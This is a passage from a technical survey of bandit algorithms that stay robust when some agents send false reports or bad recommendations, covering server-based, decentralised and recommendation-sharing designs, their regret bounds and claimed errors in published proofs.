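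4. It drops every group whose upper limit is no higher than the best lower limit.
5. If several groups are left, their clients pull their candidates a fixed number of times and report again, and the server repeats steps 3 and 4.

In a group with f = 1, suppose two honest robots name sensor 3, with averages of 0.88 and 0.91. If the Byzantine robot names sensor 1, the vote excludes it, and both remaining reports are honest. If it names sensor 3 but reports an average of 0.20, it passes the vote, and trimming leaves the report of 0.88 (assuming equal numbers of pulls). Exaggerating the number of pulls would change the Byzantine robot's limits but wouldn't help it, because the server uses only a limit within the range of the honest ones.

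### What the separate phases cost and save

Mitra and colleagues derive the number of pulls needed without Byzantine clients and find that the robust version needs the same order of pulls. In step 1, a client pulls each of its worse arms about 1/gap² times, up to a logarithmic factor, where the gap is the difference in mean reward between that arm and the best arm in the client's own set. This can waste pulls. If a client's two arms have means of 0.50 and 0.49, it needs on the order of 10,000 pulls to decide between them, even if another group has an arm with a mean of 0.90. Earlier communication would prevent this, but the server would then have to evaluate estimates from clients that were still exploring.

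The number of pulls remaining after step 1 depends on how the sets differ. Suppose one set has arms with means of 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.8 and 0.7. Ignoring constants and logarithms, clients with the first set need about 3 pulls of each arm to find the better one, and clients with the second need about 100. To compare 0.9 with 0.8, the server needs about 100 pulls of each, so clients with the first set must make about 97 more. With ten pulls between reports, this takes about ten rounds of communication. Doubling the number of pulls between reports roughly halves the number of rounds and wastes few pulls.

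One round is enough if the best arm overall leads the best arm of every other set by at least as much as the best arm in any set leads its runner-up, because step 1 has then already provided enough data for the final comparison. Large differences between the sets therefore reduce both pulls and communication. In Fed-MoM-UCB, by contrast, differences between clients increase the error, because the clients disagree about the same arm and the server cannot determine how much of the disagreement comes from honest clients.

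Later reports can also be short, because a client needs to send its average only as precisely as it has estimated it. When the client's basic margin of error is 0.05, five bits are enough.

### When users have different tastes

In the earlier example with 50 honest and 50 Byzantine agents, the server failed because it had to choose one advertisement for everybody. Suppose it can show A to the visitors of agents 1 to 50 and B to those of agents 51 to 100. Whichever half is honest then gets the better advertisement, without the server needing to know which half that is. The Byzantine agents get the advertisement they claimed to prefer, which does no harm because only the honest agents' regret counts.

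A recommendation service for people with different tastes has this freedom, since it doesn't need a single answer for all its users. *Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) studies a community whose members choose among products or resources whose quality may change over time. The honest users fall into coalitions whose members would find the same expected quality if they tried the same resource at the same time. Only a constant fraction of the community, such as 10%, needs to be honest, however large the community grows.

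A minority of honest users with similar tastes can be enough, because users can check advice for themselves. If one person in ten shares your taste and knows a good restaurant, you will find one after about ten dinners at places recommended by random strangers, even if everyone else is lying.

In the abstract of a talk on this work, Awerbuch (2005) compares honest users with similar taste to the single best fixed choice: together, they should do nearly as well as if they had all used it. The algorithm brings average regret below any chosen small constant in polylogarithmic time, meaning a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, whereas earlier methods took linear time. For a problem of size one million, the square of the logarithm is about 190. The guarantee covers how soon average regret becomes small, but unlike the √T bounds, it does not ensure that the average keeps falling towards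 zero.

### A guarantee for every group of users

The assumption that coalition members see the same expected quality can fail, for example if a merchant treats some customers worse than others. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017), a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, drops this assumption. In each round, the learner knows which user needs a decision and follows one of N decision rules, and the user then reports the result. For any set of users, regret is their total loss minus their total loss under the single rule that is best for that set. The regret guarantee holds for every set at once, including the honest users, whoever they are, and any smaller group with a common taste.

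The simplest version assumes that the learner can see afterwards how well every rule would have done. For example, a mail service choosing among spam filters can check all of them against a user's label once the user has labelled a message.

1. Keep a weight for each rule, and a participation level between 0 and 1 for each rule with each user.
2. When a user needs a decision, pick a rule with probability proportional to its weight times its participation level for that user.
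3. After the report, compare every rule's loss with the learner's expected loss. Raise a rule's participation level for this user if it did better, and lower it if it did worse.
4. Change the rule's weight according to the same comparison, multiplied by its participation level.

If a dishonest user repeatedly rates a good filter badly, the filter's participation level for that user falls towards zero. The user's reports then have almost no effect on the filter's weight, so honest users can still benefit from the filter.

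No rule can do much better than the learner in the rounds in which it participates, because otherwise its weight would grow until the learner mostly followed it. Each rule's participation levels are also nearly as favourable to it as participating only for a fixed set of users. Together, these facts prove that no rule can do much better than the learner for any fixed set of users, even though the algorithm never decides who is honest.

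The number of dishonest users affects the regret but does not have to stay below half. If each user makes n decisions, the bound for a large honest group comes to about √(cn) per honest user, ignoring constants, where c depends on the honest share:

| Honest share of users | c |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 5.6 |

A user learning alone has regret of about √(n·ln N), where N is the number of rules, and ln N is 6.9 for 1,000 rules and 13.8 for a million. If participation levels start near the honest share, learning in a group in which only 10% are honest about halves the regret with a million rules, but a group in which 1% are honest reduces it only slightly with 1,000 rules.

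Knowing who is friends with whom can lower the bound when most users are honest. Without this information, if 10% of users are dishonest, another form of the bound is about 0.32√n per user. If every user has 100 friends and only 1% of friendships connect honest and dishonest users, the bound falls to about 0.24√n. Christiano expects friendships between honest and dishonest users to be much rarer than dishonest users.

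### The limit for plain bandits

These savings largely disappear when the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose and the "rules" are the arms themselves. Christiano proves that cooperation then offers essentially no protection in the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 restaurants and each user has 500 dinners. For each user and restaurant, a coin toss decides whether the first visit is good or bad, and every repeat visit is bad. Each user can expect at least 250 bad dinners, whatever the algorithm does. But some restaurant has had visits from at most half the users, and about half of those who never went would have had a good first visit. In this construction the restaurant stays good for them until they go, so in hindsight it would have given them no bad dinners.

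These users have nothing in common except that the same untried restaurant would have suited them, and nobody could have identified them in advance. The guarantee covers them because it covers every possible set of users, which is why it is unattainable for plain bandits. Awerbuch and Kleinberg get stronger results because each restaurant has the same expected quality for all members of a coalition, so one member's experience there is evidence about what the others would experience.

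Cooperation can still help without that assumption if there are many rules but few actions. Christiano's bound for this case grows with the square root of the number of actions and depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. A service with a million rules for deciding whether to show or hide a post has only two actions, so each result provides evidence about a large share of the rules.

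## Learning from neighbours without a server

Without a server, each honest agent combines reports itself and receives them only from its neighbours, so the Byzantine fraction that matters to it is the one in its own neighbourhood. Even if only ten of 100 agents are Byzantine and each agent has ten neighbours picked at random, the chance that at least one honest agent has four or more Byzantine neighbours is about 54%.

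A Byzantine agent can also send conflicting reports, telling one neighbour that arm A is the best and another that it is the worst, and neither sees the other's message. If agents relay messages through the network, a Byzantine agent can also alter a report before passing it on. Digital signatures would expose the alteration, but the main algorithms for this problem do not use signatures and rely only on reports that come directly from neighbours.

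When all agents are honest, they can learn through gossip, in which each agent repeatedly averages its estimates with those of its neighbours, so that information spreads through the whole network. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (2025) shows that on any connected network, each worse arm can add regret of only order log T/Δ to the group's total, even if links work only some of the time. A server with everyone's data could not improve on that order.

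### Random errors and faulty links

Early work on unreliable networks assumed weaker attackers. In *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, Dubey and Pentland (2020) call an agent "byzantine" if, with probability ε, it reports a random draw from a fixed distribution instead of its true reward. Such an agent cannot plan or react, and the others relay its messages unchanged. Each agent collects the individual rewards it receives, takes a trimmed mean for each arm and runs UCB on the result.

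Although this attacker is weaker, it can do lasting damage because any record may be false. The regret bound grows without limit as a gap shrinks towards 2σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of a reward. With σ = 0.5 and one false report in a thousand, the bound does not cover gaps below about 0.03. The agents must also know ε.

Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *One More Step Towards Reality*, study messages that get lost, arrive late or change on the way. In networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others, the well-connected agents learn quickly and stop exploring. They then send messages only about good arms, so the other agents have to investigate the bad arms alone. Madhushani and colleagues let well-connected agents ignore some of the messages they receive at random, which slows their learning and keeps them exploring for longer. Random delays add regret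 that grows only logarithmically with T.

Altered messages are more harmful. If an attacker can change each reported reward by up to ε, the regret bound includes a term of order KTε per agent, even when messages travel only one step. With K = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and ε = 0.001, that term is 10,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm does not need to know ε. However, most agents copy the arm choices of a few well-placed agents, so if one of those few were Byzantine, it could control which arms its followers pull.

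### UCB with filtered reports

Zhu and colleagues use a small example to show why trimming the reports before averaging them fails to protect gossip. Four agents, one of them Byzantine, are all connected to each other. An arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each honest agent starts with one reward as its estimate. The Byzantine agent always reports 1/3. Each honest agent drops the highest and lowest of the three reports it receives and averages the remaining one with its own estimate.

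Half the time, the two honest reports are 0 and 1, so only the false report survives. After one step, the expected estimate has fallen from 0.5 to 11/24, or about 0.458. New rewards do not change the estimates on average, so the error remains and the agents keep averaging estimates that are already wrong.

In Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, Resilient Decentralized UCB, agents avoid the problem by sending only what they have observed themselves. Every agent knows f, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any agent may have. In each round, each agent does the following for every arm.

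1. It sends its neighbours its own pull count and average reward, and receives theirs.
2. It drops every neighbour whose reported count is less than its own count divided by κ, a constant of at least 1 and less than 2.
3. If more than 2f neighbours remain, it drops the f highest and f lowest averages and averages the rest with its own. Otherwise it uses only its own average.
4. It computes the confidence radius √(2g log t/s), where t is the round and s is its own pull count. If b neighbours' reports are left, g = κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)². If none are left, g = 1, which gives the ordinary UCB radius.

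It then pulls the arm with the highest estimate plus radius.

Step 2 excludes neighbours that have too little data. A Byzantine neighbour can pass this check by claiming a large count, but it gains no extra influence because all surviving reports have equal weight. Sending different reports to different neighbours doesn't help it much either, because each honest agent filters only the messages it received and never passes on the result. An agent with more than f Byzantine neighbours may make very bad choices, but it still sends true averages to everyone else.

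### What 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 neighbours guarantee

An agent with 2f or fewer neighbours always acts alone, because trimming would leave no reports. With 2f + 1 neighbours, one report can survive, but a single Byzantine neighbour can prevent this by claiming that it has never pulled the arm. Step 2 then removes that neighbour, only 2f remain, and the agent uses only its own average.

If an agent has 3f + 1 neighbours, 2f + 1 remain even if all f Byzantine ones disqualify themselves in this way, provided the honest neighbours pass step 2. The honest neighbours always pass for the honest agent that has pulled the arm least often, since none of them has a lower count. An agent that has explored more than its neighbours may still have to rely on itself.

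Zhu and colleagues prove that, on any network, each honest agent's regret stays within the bound for solo UCB as long as f is correct. They also prove that if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, the group's total regret is strictly below the sum of the solo bounds. But an agent running UCB alone often does better than its bound, so neither result proves that cooperating agents have less regret than they would alone.

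The proof of the second guarantee also has a gap. Each agent's bound depends on its widest radius over the run, adjusted for the time at which it occurs. The proof shows that in every round at least one agent has a narrower radius than it would have alone, but this may be a different agent each time. Every agent could then have its full solo radius at some point late in the run, and the sum of their bounds would hardly improve. The proof sums the agents' radii within each round and then takes the maximum over rounds, but it should take each agent's maximum before summing.

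Each agent uses only its immediate neighbours, so the network does not have to be connected, and links may change from round to round. If the 3f + 1 condition holds only in some randomly chosen rounds, the proven saving no longer grows with T.

### Why the gain is at most fourfold

The regret bound is proportional to g, which depends on how many neighbours' reports survive:

| Surviving reports | g with κ = 1 | g with κ = 1.5 |
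|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

A smaller κ gives a narrower radius, but fewer neighbours pass step 2. Because κ is at least 1 and g is at least κ/4 however many reports survive, cooperation can at best reduce the bound to a quarter of its solo value. For the two advertisements and a million visitors, the guarantee falls from 1,100 clicks to about 280 at best, whereas 100 honest agents sharing all their data could reduce it about a hundredfold.

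The limit of a quarter comes from how the proof handles false reports that survive trimming. Each one lies between two honest reports that trimming removed, so it equals a weighted average of those two. The whole estimate is then a weighted average of honest reports alone, and its variance depends on the squares of the weights. To be safe, Zhu and colleagues allow for half the total weight to fall on a single honest report, which contributes (1/2)² = 1/4.

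That case cannot occur. Each surviving false report has its own pair of honest ones, so no honest report ends up with more weight than a surviving report has. A more careful count would let g shrink in proportion to 1/b, which would also shrink the regret bound. Hu and colleagues' DeMABAR algorithm uses this count. But the count relies on the weights being fixed, which they are not, and the extra caution in g is useful.

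### Sharing the exploration: DeMABAR

In DeMABAR, neighbours divide the exploration among themselves and report only at the end of long epochs. The algorithm takes α as an input, where α is the largest Byzantine fraction in any honest agent's neighbourhood, including the agent itself, and must be below one half. For simplicity, suppose every neighbourhood has v members, and let λ = 512 ln(2MT). Epoch m works as follows.

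1. Each agent starts with an estimate D of every arm's gap. In the first epoch, D is 1 for all arms.
2. The epoch lasts Kλ·4^(m−1)/((1 − 2α)v) rounds for everyone. The agent plans to pull each arm 16λ/((1 − 2α)vD²) times, but no more than an equal share of the epoch. It gives the remaining rounds to an arm that looked best in the previous epoch. In each round, it picks an arm at random in these proportions.
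3. At the end, the agent sends its neighbours the total reward and the planned number of pulls for each arm. Dividing one by the other gives its average.
4. For each arm, it drops neighbours whose planned number is below λ/((1 − 2α)vD²). If this leaves fewer than (1 − 2α)v reports, it restores them all.
5. It removes equal numbers of the highest and lowest averages until about (1 − 2α)v are left, and averages those.
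6. The arm's new gap estimate is the difference between its average and that of the best arm, with a small safety deduction for the best arm. The estimate is never below 2^(−m).

The check in step 4 works because honest agents make more pulls than their own estimates require. Neighbours can disagree about an arm's gap, partly because a Byzantine agent may have sent them different reports. If all estimates are within their margins, two honest agents' gap estimates for the same arm differ by at most a factor of 4. The number of pulls needed depends on the square of the gap, so an agent that plans 16 times its own requirement also meets every neighbour's, even with the equal-share cap in step 2. An agent that reports too few planned pulls must then be Byzantine.

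In DeMABAR, agents pull an arm less often if it looks bad but never eliminate it, so they can correct an early mistake. This matters most when an attacker alters the rewards themselves, the other threat Hu and colleagues designed the algorithm to handle.

Each epoch is four times as long as the one before, so there are only about log(MT) epochs, and the agents send on the order of M log(MT) messages in total. Suppose there are 100 agents, all connected, with two arms, α = 0.1 and a million rounds. The first epoch lasts about 245 rounds, the sixth lasts about 250,000, and the run ends during the seventh. Each agent therefore reports six times, compared with a million times in Resilient Decentralized UCB.

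| | Resilient Decentralized UCB | DeMABAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must know | f | α |
| Byzantine neighbours tolerated | f out of 3f + 1, for a gain | Any fraction below one half |
| Reports per agent | T | Order log(MT) |
| Agent's own average | Always counts | May be trimmed like any other |
| If too few reports pass the check | Agent uses its own average | Agent restores all reports |
| Stated gain over working alone | At most fourfold | Proportional to v, up to logarithms |

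Hu and colleagues state that each honest agent's regret is at most of order

log(MT)/((1 − 2α)v) × (Σ log(MT)/Δ_k + K log(1/Δ)/Δ),

where the sum runs over the worse arms, Δ_k is the gap of arm k and Δ is the smallest gap. If neighbourhoods differ in size, the v in the first term is the smallest neighbourhood among the agent and its neighbours. In the second term, it is the smallest in the whole network, because epochs have to be long enough for the agent with the fewest neighbours. One poorly connected agent can therefore slow everyone down.

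The constants are also large. In the example with 100 agents and advertisements with click rates of 60% and 50%, the schedule has each agent show the worse advertisement to about 300,000 of its million visitors. Each agent therefore loses about 30,000 clicks, compared with a guaranteed limit of 1,100 for an agent learning alone. The two figures become equal only at about 10,000 agents. Hu and colleagues used a much smaller value in their simulations, λ = 5 ln(4M²T), which their proof does not cover.

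### The bound is too low for large neighbourhoods

DeMABAR's regret bound conflicts with the α√T limit of Mitra and colleagues. Hu and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. They compare their bound only with a lower bound by Zhu and colleagues. That lower bound also shrinks as neighbourhoods grow, and its proof covers only methods that discard 2f reports.

The conflict appears on a complete network, where every agent is a neighbour of every other and v = M. Take two arms with a gap of α/√T. Up to constants, the bound is then at most

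√T × log²(MT)/(α(1 − 2α)M).

For fixed α and T, this tends to zero as M grows. But the limit implies that false reports can cause each honest agent regret of order α√T, no matter how many agents there are.

Mitra and colleagues proved the limit for a server that gives all agents the same arm, while DeMABAR's agents choose for themselves and see their own rewards. The argument still works with a small change. Let each Byzantine agent run DeMABAR exactly as an honest agent would, but on made-up rewards in the proportions that make the two worlds of the earlier proof look alike. To an honest agent, all the others then behave the same way in both worlds, and only its own rewards differ. Suppose α = 0.1 and the gap between the arms is 0.1/√T in both worlds, which means that one arm's mean changes by 0.2/√T from one world to the other. The agent's own rewards then let it identify the right world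 at most 54% of the time. Its regret in one of the worlds is therefore still at least about 0.046√T, compared with 0.050√T for the server. (These figures are for rewards with variance 1. For clicks they are about half as large.)

Whatever the constant, the bound tends to zero as the neighbourhood grows, while the minimum does not. The theorem as stated must therefore be false for sufficiently large neighbourhoods.

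### The error in the proof

The mistake is in Lemma 4 of Hu and colleagues' appendix, for corrupted rewards, and again in Lemma 12, for Byzantine agents. As Zhu and colleagues do in their proof, they first rewrite each surviving false report as a weighted average of two honest ones. The trimmed mean then becomes a weighted average of honest reports, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to (1 − 2α)v.

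The lemma then applies a Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. This would be correct if the weights were fixed in advance, but they depend on which reports survive trimming, which in turn depends on the honest rewards and the attack. With fixed weights, the weighted average of the honest reports would equal the arm's true mean on average, because each report does, and its error would shrink as the neighbourhood grew.

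In the earlier example with nine agents, trimming removed the two false reports of 0 and the two highest honest reports. In the lemma's terms, the five lowest honest reports had weight 1 and the two highest had weight 0. Each honest report is correct on average, but keeping only the five lowest of the seven biases the estimate downward.

In a larger group of 7,000 honest agents and 2,000 Byzantine ones, the same attack leaves only the lowest 5,000 honest reports. If honest reports are normally distributed, the average of those left is about 0.48 standard errors of a single report too low. The inequality accounts for the random error, which shrinks as agents are added, but omits this shift, which does not shrink.

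Zhu and colleagues' proof also treats such weights as fixed, but there the mistake probably does no harm. Suppose an agent has 3f + 1 neighbours, f of them Byzantine, where f is large, and all honest agents have pulled an arm s times. The worst attack makes the agent average only the lower half of the honest reports. The resulting average is about 0.8 standard errors too low, or at most 0.4/√s for rewards between 0 and 1. Because g never falls below 1/4, the confidence radius after 10,000 rounds is at least 2.1/√s, which more than covers this error.

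### When the missing term matters

DeMABAR has a safety margin too, but the margin shrinks as neighbourhoods grow. Let n be the number of pulls that step 4 requires of each neighbour. The proof allows the trimmed mean an error of

√(8 ln(2MT)/((1 − 2α)vn)),

which equals one-eighth of the gap estimate D. The shift that the proof leaves out is roughly α/√n. It is smaller than the allowed error as long as

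v < 8 ln(2MT)/(α²(1 − 2α)).

For ten agents, 50,000 rounds and α = 1/3, the right-hand side is about 3,000, so a neighbourhood of ten is far below the threshold. On a complete network, M grows with v, and the two sides become equal at about 4,300 agents.

This is an optimistic estimate. When α is 1/3, the worst attack again leaves the lower half of the honest reports, and the shift is 0.8 standard errors instead of 0.33. DeMABAR's reports are also noisier than ordinary averages, because agents divide by the planned number of pulls while the actual number varies. Their standard error can be as high as 1/√n. For a complete network, 50,000 rounds and α = 1/3, in multiples of 1/√n, the figures are:

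| Agents | Error the proof allows | Rough shift, α | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The worst shift lowers the threshold from 4,300 agents to about 680. Even below that, the allowed error has to cover chance as well as the shift. The guarantee therefore looks sound for neighbourhoods of ten and doubtful for those approaching a thousand. The threshold grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so for ten agents, doubling it would take about 50 billion rounds instead of 50,000.

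The threshold is also proportional to λ. With the smaller λ from the simulations, the rough estimate for ten agents falls from 3,000 to about 35. A designer who uses this smaller λ to avoid the long epochs therefore loses most of the protection.

A better remedy is to increase the number of pulls to allow for the shift. Ignoring logarithms, DeMABAR requires about 1/(vD²) pulls from each agent for an arm with estimated gap D. Raising this to about (1/v + α²)/D², with a suitable constant, would keep the shift well below the gap. The regret bound should then contain 1/v + α² in place of 1/v. For a gap of α/√T, the additional regret is of order α√T, which matches the limit. Nobody appears to have proved such a bound for DeMABAR, but it is a safer basis for planning than the published one. It implies that, as with a server, groups much larger than 1/α² bring little further benefit.

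## Sharing only recommendations and blocking bad advisers

When there are very many arms, agents can share only the names of good arms instead of numerical reports. Each agent can test a recommended arm with its own pulls, so this can work even when most of the group is dishonest.

### Dividing the arms instead of the pulls

The design comes from GosInE, which Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2020) present in *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* as an algorithm for honest agents.

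1. The agents divide the K arms among themselves. Each gets a fixed set of about K/M arms that it never drops, plus two places for other arms.
2. In each phase, an agent runs UCB on the arms it currently has. Phases get longer over time. For example, phase j can end at round j².
3. At the end of a phase, the agent asks another agent, picked at random, for a recommendation. The other agent replies with the name of the arm it pulled most in that phase.
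4. If the recommended arm is new to the agent, it replaces whichever of the two extra arms the agent pulled less.

With 1,000 arms and 50 agents, each agent explores only 22 arms at a time. Agents recommend the arm they pulled most rather than the one with the highest average, because a few lucky pulls can give a poor arm a high average. As phases get longer, UCB gives most of an agent's pulls to the best arm in its current set. An agent that drops the best arm by mistake will get another chance to add it, because the agent with that arm in its fixed set keeps recommending it.

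Each agent's regret is of order (K/M) log T/Δ, plus a term constant in T. Chawla and colleagues prove that agents could not improve on this order even if they knew every pull and reward in the group. The network's shape affects only the constant term. If an agent makes about √t requests in the first t rounds, this term grows like M² on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and like (log M)² on a complete network. For 100 agents, M² is 10,000 and (log M)² is about 21.

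Agents in this design recommend arms to each other but don't share the results of their pulls. An agent therefore still needs about log T/Δ² pulls of its own for each suboptimal arm in its set, as it would if it worked alone. The method doesn't help with choosing between two advertisements, and it helps most when there are many more arms than agents.

### How one Byzantine agent undoes the benefit

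Vial and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine agent brings the regret guarantee back to order K log T/Δ if the other agents trust all advice. Whenever an honest agent asks the Byzantine agent for a recommendation, the Byzantine agent names a bad arm that the honest agent has not tried. The honest agent has to test that arm, and over time it tests all K arms.

This can take a long time. Suppose there are 50 honest agents, one Byzantine agent and 1,000 arms, and phase j ends at round j². The first million rounds then contain 1,000 phases, in which each honest agent asks the Byzantine agent for advice about 20 times. The bad advice roughly doubles the number of arms an honest agent explores, from 20 to 40. The Byzantine agent would need about 50,000 phases, or 2.5 billion rounds, to recommend all 1,000 arms to every honest agent. With ten Byzantine agents, however, each honest agent receives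 about 170 bad recommendations in the first million rounds.

### The blocking rule

Vial and colleagues add one step to GosInE. At the end of each phase, an agent checks the recommendation it received at the end of the previous phase. If the recommended arm is not the one the agent pulled most, the agent blocks the adviser and stops asking it for recommendations. A block made in phase j lasts until phase j^η, where η is a constant greater than 1. With η = 2, bad advice in round t leads to a block until about round t².

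Each agent keeps its own list of blocked agents, based only on its own rewards, so Byzantine agents can't get an honest agent blocked by accusing it. They also can't give more advice by sending more messages, because each agent accepts only one recommendation per phase, from an agent it chose.

Blocks can be too short or too long. If they are too short, Byzantine agents get too many chances to give bad advice. Suppose a block made in round t lasted until round 2t. Each Byzantine agent could then give a particular honest agent bad advice about 20 times in a million rounds, so ten of them could make it test 200 bad arms. This number would keep growing with T until the agent had tested every arm.

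Permanent blocks are dangerous because honest agents also give bad advice at first. An agent that has just started exploring its 20 arms may recommend the wrong one, and an agent with no good arms in its set can't recommend one until it hears of one. If agents blocked such advisers permanently, an agent could block every honest agent before any of them had found the best arm. If its own best arm had an average reward 0.1 below that of the best arm overall, it would then lose 100,000 units of reward over a million rounds.

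Squaring works because testing a bad arm in round t takes only about log t/Δ² pulls. A Byzantine agent that gives bad advice in round T could have done so before in round √T, and before that in round T^(1/4). The costs are in proportion to log T, ½ log T, ¼ log T and so on, which add up to 2 log T. However long the run, a Byzantine agent therefore costs each honest agent about as much as two bad arms. For other values of η, the sum is η/(η − 1):

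| A block made in round t lasts until | Cost of a Byzantine agent, in bad arms | End of a mistaken block made in round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t^1.2 | 6 | Round 4,000 |
| t^1.5 | 3 | Round 32,000 |
| t² | 2 | Round 1,000,000 |
| t³ | 1.5 | Round 1,000,000,000 |

In a run of a million rounds, a squared block made after round 1,000 lasts for the rest of the run. For a run of that length, a designer may prefer t^1.5, which adds slightly more regret per Byzantine agent but unblocks honest agents much sooner.

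### From early mistakes to low regret

A run with blocking has three stages. In the early stage, agents misjudge their own arms, and honest agents often block one another. By the intermediate stage, any honest agent with the best arm in its fixed set has recognised it and recommends it whenever another agent asks. The best arm spreads through the group as the early blocks expire. In the late stage, every honest agent pulls the best arm most often. Honest agents then block a Byzantine agent unless it recommends the best arm, which does no harm.

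The late stage determines regret in a long run. An honest agent has to test its own fixed set, about K/H arms, and the arms that Byzantine agents recommend. Its regret is of order

(B + K/H) log T/Δ,

and it is never above order K log T/Δ, because an agent doesn't need to test the same arm from scratch twice. Without constants, the factor that multiplies log T/Δ is:

| Arms | Honest | Byzantine | Byzantine share | With blocking | Alone |
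|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 17% | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 67% | 210 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 91% | 520 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2 | 2 |

Whether an agent has 30 arms to explore or 1,000 can determine whether it learns anything useful in the time it has. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the UCB guarantee allows about 11,000 pulls for each worse arm. At that rate, 30 arms would take about 330,000 rounds and 1,000 arms about 11 million, which is more than the million available.

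These figures assume that some honest agent has the best arm in its fixed set. GosInE does not ensure this, because it assigns some of the arms to Byzantine agents. If ten of 60 agents are Byzantine, the best arm has a one-in-six chance of being in one of their sets. Agents can instead pick their fixed sets at random, but the sets then overlap and have to be larger. For a 99% chance that at least one of 50 honest agents has the best arm, each needs about 90 arms instead of 20. With five honest agents, each needs about 600 instead of 200. The factors of 30 and 210 then become about 100 and 610.

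Agents need a rough estimate of H to choose the size of the sets. If they overestimate H, the sets will be too small and the best arm may be in none of them, in which case honest advice can't help agents find it.

### Why a dishonest majority is tolerable

A server that combines numbers needs an honest majority because it has only the agents' reports to rely on. When agents share only recommendations, each agent tests the advice with its own pulls, which Byzantine agents cannot falsify. It needs to hear the name of the best arm only once, from any agent, and it loses only the time it spends testing false names. The number of Byzantine agents relative to the number of arms therefore matters, not their share of the group.

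The last row of the table shows that this does not contradict the one-half limit. With two arms and 50 Byzantine agents among 100, the bound is no better than that for an agent working alone. A recommendation saves an agent exploration only if there are many other arms it can leave to others.

This approach is robust because agents test advice and block those who give bad advice. Hu and colleagues instead attribute the robustness to the division of arms among agents, which they say limits the damage that any one Byzantine agent can do. But GosInE divides the arms in the same way, and a single Byzantine agent defeats it.

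Awerbuch and Kleinberg also dealt with dishonest majorities, but by a different method. According to Christiano's *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016), each user in their algorithm finds either a good arm or one other user to delegate its decisions to. That user may in turn delegate them to someone else.

Christiano's own algorithm loses much less to bad advisers because users learn after each decision how every option would have turned out. Its loss from not knowing whom to trust depends only on the logarithm of 1/h, where h is the honest share of users. Some loss is unavoidable, because even if all users are honest, they may belong to 1/h groups with unrelated tastes. A newcomer who knows how everyone else is grouped would still have to find out which group they belong to. The loss is logarithmic because the newcomer can check all the groups' choices at once. A bandit agent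 has to pull every recommended arm separately, so its loss grows in proportion to B.

The choice between sharing recommendations and pooling rewards depends mainly on the number of arms. With ten arms and 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, the blocking bound shows no gain, while a group that pools rewards with a suitable robust rule could need only a few percent of the pulls that an agent would need alone. With 1,000 arms and 15 agents, ten of them Byzantine, robust pooling is impossible, but recommendations can still reduce regret.

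### How honest agents come to block each other

The bound above is for a complete network, in which every agent can ask every other. In a sequel, *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022), Vial and colleagues found that their blocking rule can fail badly on other networks. On a line, where each honest agent has at most two honest neighbours, regret can be nearly linear until a time that is doubly exponential in the number of arms and honest agents.

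On a complete network, every agent can directly ask the agent whose fixed set contains the best arm. On a line, word of the best arm has to pass through agents that don't know it yet. Until those agents learn of it, they may honestly recommend arms that are worse than the ones their neighbours already have.

In one example of how the delays can build up, honest agents 1, 2, 3 and so on form a line, and only agent 1 has the best arm in its fixed set. One Byzantine agent is a neighbour of every honest agent, and blocks made in phase j last until phase j².

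1. Shortly before phase 4, the Byzantine agent recommends to agent 3 an arm that is a little better than any agent 2 has. When agent 3 next asks agent 2, the advice it gets is worse than this arm, so it blocks agent 2 until phase 16.
2. Agent 2 now hears of the best arm from agent 1. It asks agent 3 for advice, receives an inferior arm and blocks agent 3 as well. Two honest agents have now blocked each other.
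3. Around phase 16, just before agent 3 hears of the best arm from agent 2, the Byzantine agent does the same to agent 4, using a slightly better arm than before. Agent 4 blocks agent 3 until phase 256.
4. Agent 5 then blocks agent 4 until phase 65,536, and agent 6 blocks agent 5 until phase 4.3 billion.

The delay squares with each agent along the line. If phase j ends at round j², agent 5 can't learn the best arm from agent 4 until about round 4.3 billion. The Byzantine agent is never blocked, because every arm it recommends is an improvement. It needs a new arm for each step, so both the number of arms and the number of agents limit the delay.

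The attack works only if agents happen to ask one another in the right order. But each delay is the square of the one before, so T rounds contain only about log log T steps. If each step succeeds with some fixed probability, they all succeed with probability one over a power of log T. Expected regret is then T divided by a power of log T, which is why it is called "nearly" linear.

The defence causes the doubly exponential delay. GosInE doesn't have this delay when every agent is honest, because a poor network then adds a constant that grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

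### A more patient rule

In the sequel, an agent blocks an adviser only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The agent's own favourite, the arm it pulls most, has stayed the same for a long time.
2. The agent has given the recommended arm few pulls, which suggests that the arm is clearly worse and has not just narrowly lost to the favourite.

For the first condition, "a long time" means since a phase earlier than about j^(1/η), where j is the current phase. With η = 2, an agent in phase 10,000 might block a neighbour only if its favourite has been the same since phase 50. Any block the neighbour made by phase 50 expired by phase 2,500, so the neighbour has since had thousands of phases to ask the agent for advice.

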